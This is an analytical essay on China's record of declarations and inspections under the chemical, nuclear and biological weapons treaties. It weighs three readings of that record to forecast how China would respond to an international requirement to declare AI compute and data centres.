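# China's record of declarations and inspections under the chemical, nuclear and biological weapons treaties, and what it predicts for AI compute

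## What the chemical, nuclear and biological treaties ask states to declare

China is a party to the three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997. Under these treaties and some looser commitments related to them, China makes declarations, which are formal statements to an international body or to other states, about its chemical industry, parts of its nuclear industry and its biological research. It also lets international inspectors into some of the sites. No treaty yet requires anyone to declare AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. If China were asked to do so, its record with chemicals, plutonium and laboratories would be among the better guides to how it would respond.

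Judging that record requires knowing the rules, which vary considerably in strictness. Some duties are legally binding because they are part of a treaty in force, and a state that neglects them violates international law. Others are only politically binding. Governments agreed to them at a conference or in a diplomatic note, and a government that stops fulfilling them breaks a promise but does not violate international law.

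### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. Most declarations under the treaty concern ordinary industry, because many chemicals that can kill people are also used to make plastics, inks and pesticides.

A state must submit its initial declaration within 30 days of the Chemical Weapons Convention taking effect for it. The checklist in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) includes any current stocks of chemical weapons, every plant that has made them since 1 January 1946, any chemical weapons that another state abandoned on its territory, its riot control agents, and the civil plants that handle chemicals covered by the treaty.

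After that, states make declarations every year, covering both past and planned activities. A state reports what its plants did in a given year within 90 days of the end of that year, normally by 31 March. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the deadlines for declaring 2026 production plans as 2 October 2025 for the most dangerous chemicals and 1 November 2025 for the less dangerous ones. If a factory then adds something to its plans, the government has to tell the OPCW at least five days before the work begins. States with nothing to report need not file, so a missing declaration is hard to interpret. In 2025 the OPCW had to write to eight states that had reported activities for 2023 and then sent nothing for 2024.

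The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their use in war and in commerce. A fourth category covers factories that make no listed chemical. The table gives the yearly amounts above which a state must declare a plant and those above which inspectors may visit it.

| Class | Typical contents | Declare a plant above | Inspect a plant above | Notice, and length of visit |
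|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons with almost no other use, such as sarin | Special rules for the few permitted sites | Any declared production site | 24 hours; no time limit |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times those amounts | 48 hours; up to 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; up to 24 hours |
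| Other chemical plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; up to 24 hours |

The last class is by far the largest. It includes makers of solvents, resins and drug ingredients, which the treaty covers because some of their equipment could also produce chemical weapons. The OPCW (2025) reported 200 industry inspections in 2024: 137 at plants in this class, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. Some members think this is too few. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (March 2026), the British representative, Rampling, supported going back to 241.

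All 200 were routine inspections, in which inspectors visit a declared site to check what the state had declared there. UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide by the British government office that escorts the inspectors, describes such a visit. Two to four inspectors arrive at a designated airport and hand over their mandate. The company briefs them for up to three hours, often with a tour, and then they walk through the plant and read its records. They check whether the declared figures are correct, whether anyone is diverting listed chemicals to a forbidden purpose, and whether the site contains undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. An algorithm picks the sites based on risk and the time since the last visit. British Schedule 2 sites have had an inspection every three or four years on average.

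Routine inspections start from the declaration, so they are poorly suited to finding a site that a government has left out. The negotiators added challenge inspections for that case. Any member that suspects another of a violation can demand one at any site, declared or not. The host gets 12 hours' notice, and a larger team than in a routine inspection may work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

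The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state has asked for a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. States worried about Syria, Ukraine or the use of nerve agent in Britain asked for specially arranged missions instead. The usual explanation is that an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and invites a challenge in return. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members also had yet to name points of entry for an inspection team. The only inspection right that covers undeclared sites is therefore untested for China and every other member.

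### Complete, correct and on time

The OPCW wants members to make "timely submission of complete and accurate annual declarations", according to the January 2025 edition of its *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). A declaration is complete if it covers everything it should, accurate if what it states is true, and timely if it arrives by the agreed date. A government can do well on two of these and badly on the third.

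A declaration can be on time and correct but still incomplete. Suppose a factory makes 500 tonnes of phosgene a year for the plastics trade, and also five tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is used to make some inks and mustard gas. The government sends its declaration to The Hague on 20 March, eleven days before the deadline, and gives the exact phosgene figure. But it leaves out the thiodiglycol, which has to be declared above one tonne.

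Inspectors might well visit this factory, since 500 tonnes of phosgene is above the inspection limit. They would compare the phosgene records with the declared figure and find that they match. They would get into the smaller building only if they noticed something odd and then negotiated with their hosts over how much they could see. A routine inspection that finds no problems is therefore good evidence that what a state declared is correct, but much weaker evidence that it declared everything it should have.

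Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons stockpile. The OPCW verified the stockpile's destruction but spent the following decade questioning whether the declaration was complete. The government fell in December 2024. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old regime told inspectors about another location, and the OPCW (2026) advised the new authorities to secure the undeclared items there because some might count as chemical weapons. Years of inspection had given the OPCW good reason to doubt the declaration, but identifying this site took insiders and a change of government.

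Timeliness is much easier to follow from outside, because the OPCW publishes the date of every filing but keeps the contents confidential. Its annual report still refers to one former owner of chemical weapons only as "a State Party", at that government's request. Even the dates can mislead. The June 2025 edition of the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) put 69 of 83 states, or 83 percent, on time with their reports for 2024. By the following March seven more states had filed late, which lowered the share to 69 of 90, or about 77 percent. The OPCW also counts a whole filing as on time if any part of it met the deadline. Lateness is often trivial. Belgium, for example, missed the 2025 deadline by a day. Whether a state files on time is therefore weak evidence of whether it is concealing anything.

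### Nuclear material

The NPT divides its members into two groups with different duties. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Safeguards are accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each of these states is legally required to give the IAEA a complete opening inventory, report all changes to it within 30 days of the end of each month, and supply the designs of its plants.

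Safeguards are meant to show that civil uranium and plutonium are not going into bombs. They have much less purpose in a state that may lawfully make bombs, and the NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their own plants. These states accept some anyway, originally for commercial reasons. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear firms but not their American and British competitors. The United States and Britain responded by offering to open civil plants of their own to inspection, and France, the Soviet Union and China later also made offers.

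The result is the voluntary offer agreement, under which the state lists plants, the IAEA selects the ones it wants to inspect, and the state can take plants off the list again. China's version is the IAEA's *Agreement of 20 September 1988*. The choice of plants is voluntary, but once the agreement is in force, its procedures legally bind the state. China can leave a civil reactor off its list without breaking a rule, because the list was never meant to cover everything. The completeness test, which is so important for chemicals, therefore hardly applies to the list.

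The Additional Protocol adds a second layer to safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared plants passed inspection. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model protocol. A state that adopts it in full also reports its uranium mines, fuel research, manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of nuclear equipment. Inspectors may visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. A state may decline to sign a protocol, but a protocol in force is legally binding. The five nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept. The IAEA published China's protocol in April 2002.

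A separate arrangement covers plutonium. Reprocessing plants extract it from spent reactor fuel, and it can go into new fuel or into weapons, so neighbours like to know how much a country holds. In late 1997 nine states (the five nuclear-weapon states, plus Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland) sent the IAEA matching notes adopting common guidelines. The IAEA published these as INFCIRC/549, and its catalogue page, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*, lists what has followed. Each state promised to report two sets of figures every year, as of 31 December: its unirradiated civil plutonium, mostly material already separated from spent fuel, and an estimate of the plutonium still inside spent civil fuel. The reports exclude military plutonium unless a government decides that its armed forces no longer need it.

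This promise is politically binding, and the guidelines do not provide for inspections. The IAEA passes the figures on to its members and the public. Japan's filings give an idea of normal practice. After the first, its notes are dated between June and November of the following year, and the most recent, for stocks at the end of 2024, is dated 8 August 2025.

The NPT national report is the loosest of the nuclear arrangements. NPT members hold a review conference every five years or so, and at the 2000 and 2010 conferences they agreed that states should report regularly on how they carry out the treaty, above all on disarmament. The 2010 conference encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on a standard form and let them decide how often to report and what to include. A report may describe warheads, doctrine, safeguards and help with civil nuclear power. Each government writes its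 own report, which is public, and no international body verifies it.

### Biological research

The BWC bans biological weapons but created no inspectorate, and its text does not require regular declarations. In 1986 its members filled part of the gap with confidence-building measures (CBMs), a politically binding yearly exchange of information. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), each state should submit a CBM report by 15 April covering the previous calendar year, even if it only ticks "nothing to declare" on the cover sheet.

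States fill in six forms. Form A covers laboratories that work to very high safety standards and, in a second part, national programmes to defend against biological weapons. Form B covers unusual disease outbreaks, Form C covers policy on publishing research, and Form E covers laws and regulations. Form F covers a state's past offensive and defensive programmes, and Form G covers its vaccine factories. Form D, on contacts between scientists, was removed in 2011.

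No one verifies what states report. The support unit, a small United Nations office in Geneva, collects and posts the reports but has no mandate to analyse them and no budget to translate them. Other members can read the reports and ask questions, but they cannot send an inspector to a laboratory to check Form A. In 2012 and 2013 members agreed that a state new to the exchange could begin with a "less than perfect" report and improve it later without penalty. Participation first reached half of the membership in 2021, when 92 states filed.

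The United Nations makes a report public on its web page for the exchange, UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions*, only if the government that filed it consents. Between 2017 and 2021, about 35 to 40 percent of reports were public. Negotiations on a BWC protocol with inspections collapsed in 2001. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue in CBW Magazine (2025) that an effective BWC would need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the CWC, though they think any such step is unlikely soon.

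### The arrangements side by side

In the table, "restricted" means that the international body, and in some cases other member states, can read a declaration but the public cannot.

| Arrangement | Legally or politically binding | Inspectors | Civil or military matter | Public or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC declarations | Legally | Routine inspections; challenge inspections possible but never used | Both | Restricted, apart from filing dates |
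| IAEA safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states | Legally | Yes, covering all nuclear material in peaceful use | Civil | Restricted |
| Voluntary offer agreement | Legally, for plants that the state chooses to list | Yes, at plants that the IAEA selects from the list | Civil | Restricted |
| Additional Protocol in a nuclear-weapon state | Legally, for measures that the state chooses to accept | Only as far as the state has accepted them | Mainly civil | Restricted |
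| Civil plutonium report | Politically | No | Civil | Public |
| NPT national report | Politically | No | Both | Public |
| BWC CBM report | Politically | No | Both | Public only if the state consents |

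## Three readings of China's record

The Chinese and American governments agree that China has filed a biological CBM report every year since the late 1980s, but disagree about whether the reports leave out the parts that matter. Similarly, in much of the argument over China's record, both sides mostly accept the filing dates and inspection counts but dispute what these are evidence of.

The Chinese government believes it keeps its promises. The US State Department and some American critics of arms control think that China reports what is harmless and omits what is sensitive. Researchers who study verification (how states check each other's compliance) expect any government's conduct to depend mainly on what an agreement requires and how well others can check compliance. Few of these people have written about how China would declare its AI compute, so most of their forecasts are inferences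 from what they say about other technologies.

### The Chinese government's case

China's main recent account of its conduct is a white paper, China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). A shorter statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), goes through the treaties one by one. Together with remarks by Chinese diplomats, they support this argument:

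1. China has signed every international non-proliferation treaty, and it sends in its declarations on time.
2. It has more declared chemical plants than any other member of the CWC and has received more inspections, 701 by the end of 2024.
3. It accepts more nuclear inspection than the NPT requires of it. It volunteered civilian plants for IAEA safeguards, and it was the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the legal steps for an Additional Protocol.
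4. It discloses less about its nuclear weapons because it has far fewer than the United States or Russia, and equal openness between unequal forces would be unfair.
5. China therefore keeps its agreements. Where it discloses little, it either promised little or has a legitimate security reason.

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, made the point about size in February 2026, when he told a conference in Geneva that China's arsenal was "not on the same scale" as the largest one, the Star Tribune reported. He called demands for three-way talks with the United States and Russia "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible". Shen was rejecting negotiations, not explaining a missing report, so applying his point to declarations is an inference. The inference is fairly natural, because a small force is safer if an attacker cannot be sure how many weapons it has or where they are. Disclosing a figure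 may therefore harm China more than it harms the United States.

The claims about chemicals are the strongest part of this case, but they show less than the white paper implies. The chemical treaty requires members to accept inspections, the number a country receives depends partly on how many plants it has, and routine inspections are weak evidence that a country has declared everything. China chooses which civilian nuclear plants to list for safeguards, and the IAEA chooses among those, although the ministry's wording suggests that China placed its civilian plants in general under safeguards.

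The ministry's paper does not mention the civil plutonium reports, which China has stopped filing. The small-arsenal argument explains the missing reports only if civil plutonium could also supply weapons. Also, if China is less open because its arsenal is small, it should become more open as the arsenal grows. But the arsenal has grown quickly in recent years, and China stopped filing the reports anyway.

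Any prediction for AI compute from this case has to be based on the government's general principles. The ministry wants non-proliferation rules to be "fair, rational and non-discriminatory", with every country taking part. The white paper uses the phrase "fair, cooperative, balanced and effective" arms control, which China (2026) repeated in its March statement to the OPCW's Executive Council. The ministry also wants developing countries to have access to technology with both civil and military uses. It cites a December 2024 General Assembly resolution, adopted on China's initiative, that called for an end to "undue restrictions" on such access.

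On these principles, China would declare its civil data centres on time and admit inspectors to them if a treaty put the same duties on everyone. It would probably resist a declaration demanded only of China and the United States, and it might ask Washington to relax its export controls on AI chips in return. It would keep its military compute out of both declarations and inspections. Because China is behind the United States in advanced AI chips, its diplomats could reuse their argument about its small nuclear arsenal almost unchanged.

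### The sceptics' case

The sceptics' evidence about the treaties comes mainly from the U.S. State Department (2025), whose yearly report assesses how well other countries comply with arms control agreements. The argument about AI comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Put together, the case is:

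1. China files reports but leaves out military matters. For example, its biological reports have never mentioned the weapons programme that the State Department believes it once ran.
2. China is so secretive about activities that others cannot inspect, such as work at its nuclear test site, that they cannot rule out violations.
3. American law would force American companies to obey an AI agreement. In China the Communist Party is above the law and could let its own side ignore the rules.
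4. Nobody can inspect AI well enough to catch a government that cheats.
5. China would therefore sign an AI agreement, declare the harmless part of its compute and cheat with the rest.

Neither source makes this whole argument. The State Department supplies the first two premises but makes no claim about AI agreements. Its language on China is also milder than its language on Russia and North Korea, which it finds "in violation" of the BWC. It writes that China's activities raise "concerns" and that it lacks the information to tell whether China ever dismantled its old programme. That lack of evidence is compatible with both a concealed programme and an unreported dismantling.

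Dodge and Hochberg go much further. They write that China favours international controls on AI because it is behind and because "Beijing intends to cheat". In their view, an agreement that slowed everyone else while China sped up would help it catch up. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct in the Cold War. They add that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while an adversary willing to break the rules learned more and could gain an advantage.

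They argue that AI is too general to verify. The same model can help a lawyer or a hacker, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. They think computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity are unsuited to "inspections or ceilings". They cite two examples to show that even chips are hard to control. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. They put the chance that a treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero", and instead want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent.

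The evidence for China's intentions is thin. Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss China's record on chemicals, nuclear safeguards or biology. They rely on its conduct under trade agreements, and their example is an article about the decline of the American telecoms firm Lucent. They do cite the State Department's 2025 compliance report, but for Russia's violations. Readers therefore have to make the inference from China's weapons declarations to cheating on AI themselves. The smuggling cases involve Chinese buyers evading American export controls, which China never agreed to and openly opposes, so they do not show that China would break its own promises.

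There is also a tension in their policy. They want export controls to cover "the chips already in the wild", which would require the United States to know roughly where those chips are. If it can know that, a compute declaration is not hopeless, because much of it would be a count of chips and sites. Their example of the lawyer and the hacker is a good objection to rules about what people do with AI, but a weaker one to an inventory of chips.

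Their point about unequal enforcement is harder to answer. Employees of American companies can go to the press or to court, so the United States would find it difficult to hide a large data centre from its own public. If China could hide one more easily, an agreement with mediocre checks would constrain the United States more than China.

The two sources imply somewhat different forecasts. The State Department's findings suggest that China would file its declaration on time but leave out military and other sensitive sites. Dodge and Hochberg expect it to disregard the rules generally, including in civil industry. The first forecast could be right even if China mostly followed the rules in civil industry.

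### The verification researchers' case

The researchers mostly write about states in general, and they have little to say about whether China is trustworthy. Their case is:

1. Any government might cheat if it expected to get away with it, so an agreement should not depend on good character.
2. In nuclear arms control, the systems with the strongest checks have no known major failures. Several states built secret plants under weaker systems.
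3. A government's conduct under an agreement is therefore evidence mainly about what that agreement required and checked.
4. With enough preparation, states could check large AI data centres about as well as they have checked nuclear activities.
5. What China would do under a compute declaration therefore depends more on the design of the declaration than on China's character.

The historical evidence comes from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Dozens of states have nuclear plants under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, which began about fifty years ago. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from them. During the same period, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities elsewhere, and the safeguards did not detect them. Some of Iraq's secret work went on in buildings next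 to declared ones. National character cannot easily explain why the same government behaved differently depending on whether inspectors measured what was in the building.

The evidence is weaker for the best systems. The Additional Protocol has existed only since the late 1990s, and Baker calls it nearly untested against secret facilities, because no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret fuel plant while bound by it. The protocol may deter cheating, or states planning to cheat may avoid signing it. Some secret programmes may also remain undiscovered, although Baker thinks there are probably few, since governments often want others to know about their weapons and new leaders often expose old programmes.

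Applying this to China is an inference from evidence that fits it imperfectly. The safeguards record concerns non-nuclear-weapon states, and China is not one of them. The other main evidence comes from treaties between Washington and Moscow, which China never joined. One of these, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, had no verification of its own, and it also shows that a state can have other reasons to comply. According to Baker, American intelligence agencies judged that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections ended, but that Russia would probably comply anyway because a large arsenal was expensive to maintain.

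Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, start from an assumption similar to Dodge and Hochberg's. They design checks for a "covert adversary", a state that follows the rules only as far as it might be caught breaking them, and argue that an agreement is unlikely to change what states do if nobody can detect defection. They differ from Dodge and Hochberg on whether detection is possible. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because governments would be reluctant to let anyone look. They also expect states to rely heavily on satellites and intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

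Baker reaches "qualified optimism" by a similar argument. States would first have to develop ways of inspecting chips without exposing the secrets on them. They would also have to set up a limited system early and strengthen it later, as happened with nuclear inspections. The openness this would need has some precedent. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear power plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

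A later article, *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), comes closest to the case of China. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. He warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If one side thought that a lead in AI would be permanent, it would have little reason to give the other side notice. He also warns that better checks may make agreement harder. A government that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. How much checking is enough is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from seismologists.

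The forecast for AI compute is therefore conditional. If inspectors could check the chips at declared sites and other governments had a fair chance of finding undeclared sites, China's declaration would probably be close to complete. If the declaration were a yearly form that nobody verified, it would likely have large gaps, and so would other countries' declarations. If China saw no benefit in mutual disclosure, there might be no agreement.

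### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

A recent accusation shows how the same evidence can fit all three views. China and the United States have signed but not ratified the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and is not in force. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He said China had tried to hide its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests.

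The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, said that both events were far below that level and that this data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region of China's test site that was consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

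Decoupling widens the gap in coverage. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report estimating that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The network might still detect such an explosion at a known test site, where it can compare new signals with old ones, but telling it apart from an earthquake would be harder.

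The Chinese government regards this as an accusation without proof, while sceptics think it is what successful concealment would look like. A verification researcher would point out that the treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force. Baker wrote in 2023 that signatories were generally thought to have kept to the ban, and the accusation weakens that judgement but does not disprove it. It should not change anyone's view much, because the evidence is roughly what people holding any of the three views would expect.

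### Where the three cases part

The three readings differ on four questions. Some of the answers in the table are inferences from the wider arguments, especially the answers about why reports stopped, because none of the three readings addresses that question directly.

| Question | Chinese government | Sceptics | Verification researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the declarations complete? | Yes, as far as each arrangement requires | No, military matters are missing | Unknown wherever nobody can look beyond declared sites |
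| Why did some reports stop? | China may limit voluntary disclosure for its own security | China had something new to hide | The promise was voluntary, and breaking it cost little |
| Does the line between civil and military work explain the gaps? | Yes, and states may keep military secrets | Yes, and China uses it to hide what matters | Partly, because many agreements cover only civil work |
| Does a treaty record carry over to a new technology? | Yes, as evidence of good faith | Yes, as evidence of bad faith | Only where the new agreement has similar duties and checks |

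Completeness is the most important of these questions for AI compute and the hardest to settle. A declaration can be complete in the sense that it covers everything the rules require, and still leave out what a rival most wants to know. The Chinese government usually defends its record by saying that it declared what the rules require, while its critics often object to what it left out beyond that. A fair comparison has to start with the rules and then look at what other states left out under the same rules.

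Reports that China stopped making are a better test of its motives than reports it never made. China once thought its civil plutonium figures safe to publish, so something must have changed, whether the material, its possible uses, China's view of its rivals or the effort it was willing to make. A public explanation would help show which of these changed.

The split between civil and military work makes it hard to choose between the sceptics and the verification researchers. Inspectors have the most access in the civil chemical industry, where China probably has little to hide, and none in biological defence or nuclear weapons, where it may have a lot. If China's declarations about its chemical industry are better, the reason could be the inspections or the harmlessness of the subject. The most informative cases are those that break this pattern, such as strong checks on a sensitive subject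 or a weak promise about a civil one. The plutonium reports come close to being a weak promise about a civil subject.

The Chinese government and the sceptics both treat the record as a sign of what kind of state China is, so both expect it to carry over to AI. Daley gives a reason to doubt that it will. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality, but countries racing for a lasting lead in AI might have no such reason for restraint. China would gain very little by hiding a phosgene plant, but if its leaders came to think a hidden data centre could decide the race, nearly thirty years of chemical declarations would be a poor guide to what they would do.

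## Chemical industry declarations and inspections

Foreign inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants more than 500 times since 1997, so the civil chemical industry is one of the best places to check China's declarations. Recent filing dates support China's claim that it files its declarations on time. Inspection reports are confidential, so China is the only source for the claim that inspectors found nothing seriously wrong. Very little of this evidence helps show whether China failed to declare any plants.

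### From the plant to The Hague

An imaginary firm in Jiangsu province makes 400 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus. The treaty binds governments, so the firm's duty to report comes from Chinese law. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the main rules: the Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals (1995, amended 2011), the detailed rules for applying them (1997, amended 2018), and the list of controlled chemicals (1996, amended 2020).

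The firm files online, as firms have done since China's declaration of plans for 2016, according to the government's yearly report on carrying out the treaty, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. Officials at each level of government can check and manage the entries in the same system. Where the chemical industry is large, a county or city office deals with the firm first. The provincial office comes next, and then a national office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which runs the system day to day. China sends the national declaration to The Hague, including what Hong Kong and Macao have collected under their own laws.

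According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023), a joint meeting of 17 government departments ranks above the national office, decides policy and coordinates the reception of inspectors. Firms also need permits to build controlled chemical plants and to make, import or export controlled chemicals, according to the same report. The officials who issue these permits therefore have their own record of which plants exist, and can use it to notice when a plant fails to file a declaration. There is no public information on how often they do this.

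### How many plants, and how many visits

Almost all the published figures for China come from the Chinese government. In March 2015 it declared 1,425 plants: 38 that handled Schedule 2 chemicals, 176 that handled Schedule 3 chemicals and 1,211 that made unlisted organic chemicals. It separately declared its few Schedule 1 sites, which mostly relate to military research. The national office's report for 2016, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, gives 1,347 plants, 26 percent of the world total of 5,220. By 2023 the number was 1,450.

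| Period or date | Declared plants | Share of world total | Inspections in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,347 | 26% | 28 industrial, 38 of all kinds |
| 2018 to 2022 | – | – | 75 industrial |
| April 2023 | 1,450, of which 1,390 open to inspection | About 28% of plants open to inspection | 475 industrial since 1997, 621 of all kinds |
| End of 2024 | – | – | 508 industrial since 1997, 701 of all kinds |
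| March 2025 | – | – | 710 of all kinds since 1997 |

Most inspections outside industry concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China. China's *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025) gives the latest figure for industrial inspections, 33 a year for three consecutive years.

These figures do not quite fit together. China counted 75 industry inspections from 2018 to the end of 2022 and 84 from 2018 to April 2023, so nine of the 475 took place in early 2023 and about 466 before that. Adding 33 a year for 2023 and 2024 would give 532 by the end of 2024, but the white paper gives 508. The two figures may count different things, or one of them may be wrong. China would gain nothing by misleading the OPCW about this, since the OPCW has its own record of inspections. Still, the Chinese totals are best treated as approximate. The yearbook of UNODA,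 the United Nations disarmament office, gives them some outside support by recording the 500th industry inspection in China in 2024.

China probably receives more inspections than any other country, as it often says, but each Chinese plant is less likely to be inspected than a plant elsewhere. China has 1,390 plants open to inspection and receives 33 inspections a year, so about 2.4 percent of its plants are inspected in a given year. Worldwide, the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, when 5,072 plants were open to inspection. Excluding China, the rate was about 4.5 percent. There was a similar gap in 2016, when China had 26 percent of the declared plants but received 12 percent of the industry inspections.

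The main reason is a treaty rule, applying to every member, that limits how many inspections of Schedule 3 plants and makers of unlisted chemicals a country must accept in a year. For a country with a large industry, the limit is 20 for the two classes together. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) explains that when the selection produces more inspections than a country's limit, the extra ones go to other countries. India's total for the two classes reached 20 in 2014 and 2017 and has never gone higher, which is consistent with the limit. If China also reaches 20, the other 13 or so of its yearly inspections must be at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, which the limit does not cover.

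Inspectors have therefore never visited many of China's plants. Even if each of the 475 inspections up to April 2023 had been at a different plant, and all those plants were still open, more than 900 of the 1,390 would have had no visit. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020) sorts each country's uninspected makers of unlisted chemicals into three groups, and the largest national totals in these groups were 299, 338 and 301. The report does not name the country, but these totals almost certainly belong to one member with about 940 uninspected plants, and China is the obvious candidate. This is indirect evidence that China's declaration is as large as its government says.

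It is harder to judge whether the declaration includes every plant it should. The number of declared plants rose by less than 2 percent between 2015 and 2023. The published totals cannot show whether new plants went undeclared, large plants replaced small ones, or firms closed as fast as others opened.

### China's filing dates and everyone else's

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs claims that China has submitted every initial and annual declaration about its chemical industry on time since 1997. The OPCW has published its own record of recent filings, which also covers India, the United States and Germany.

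| Declaration and deadline | China | India | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities in 2024, due 31 March 2025 | 12 and 21 March | 28 March | 17 and 28 March | 3 and 28 March |
| Schedule 1 plans for 2026, due 2 October 2025 | 15 September | 30 September | 30 September | None listed |
| Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2026, due 1 November 2025 | 31 October | 30 October | 29 October | 23 October |
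| Activities in 2025, due 31 March 2026 | On time | On time | On time | On time |

China met all four deadlines, usually with a few days to spare, and so did the other three countries whenever they had something to file. The worldwide record is worse. The OPCW reported that 76 of the 102 states that filed for 2023 (about 75 percent) met the deadline. For 2022, the OPCW (2024) counted 17 states that had something to declare and filed late.

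China is therefore punctual, but that is ordinary for a country with a big chemical industry and a well-staffed ministry. All three readings of its record would predict this punctuality, so it does little to show which is right.

### What inspectors find

Declarations often contain mistakes. In 2024 inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" at the 200 industrial sites they visited, but 11 inspections left "issues requiring further attention". After 108 visits, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Three more visits were to wrongly declared plants that were not subject to inspection. These are world totals, and the OPCW does not say which countries they concern.

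China told the other members in November 2025 that it had received over 500 industry inspections "without a single issue requiring further attention". If true, this is a remarkable record, because about 5.5 percent of inspections worldwide left such an issue in 2024. At that rate, a country with 33 inspections in a year would have a 15 percent chance of getting through them all without an issue, but the chance of getting through 500 would be less than one in a billion.

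The calculation is crude, because it applies one year's rate to almost three decades and treats every inspection as equally risky. It still suggests that Chinese inspections differ from others, or that China uses the phrase more narrowly than the OPCW does. Good preparation could explain much of the difference, since the government trains firms and local officials to receive inspectors, and central and local officials help at the plant. A sceptic would reply that a careful cheat would also rehearse and keep tidy records. China's statement also doesn't cover how often inspectors recommended that it add information to its declarations, which happened in 54 percent of inspections worldwide in 2024.

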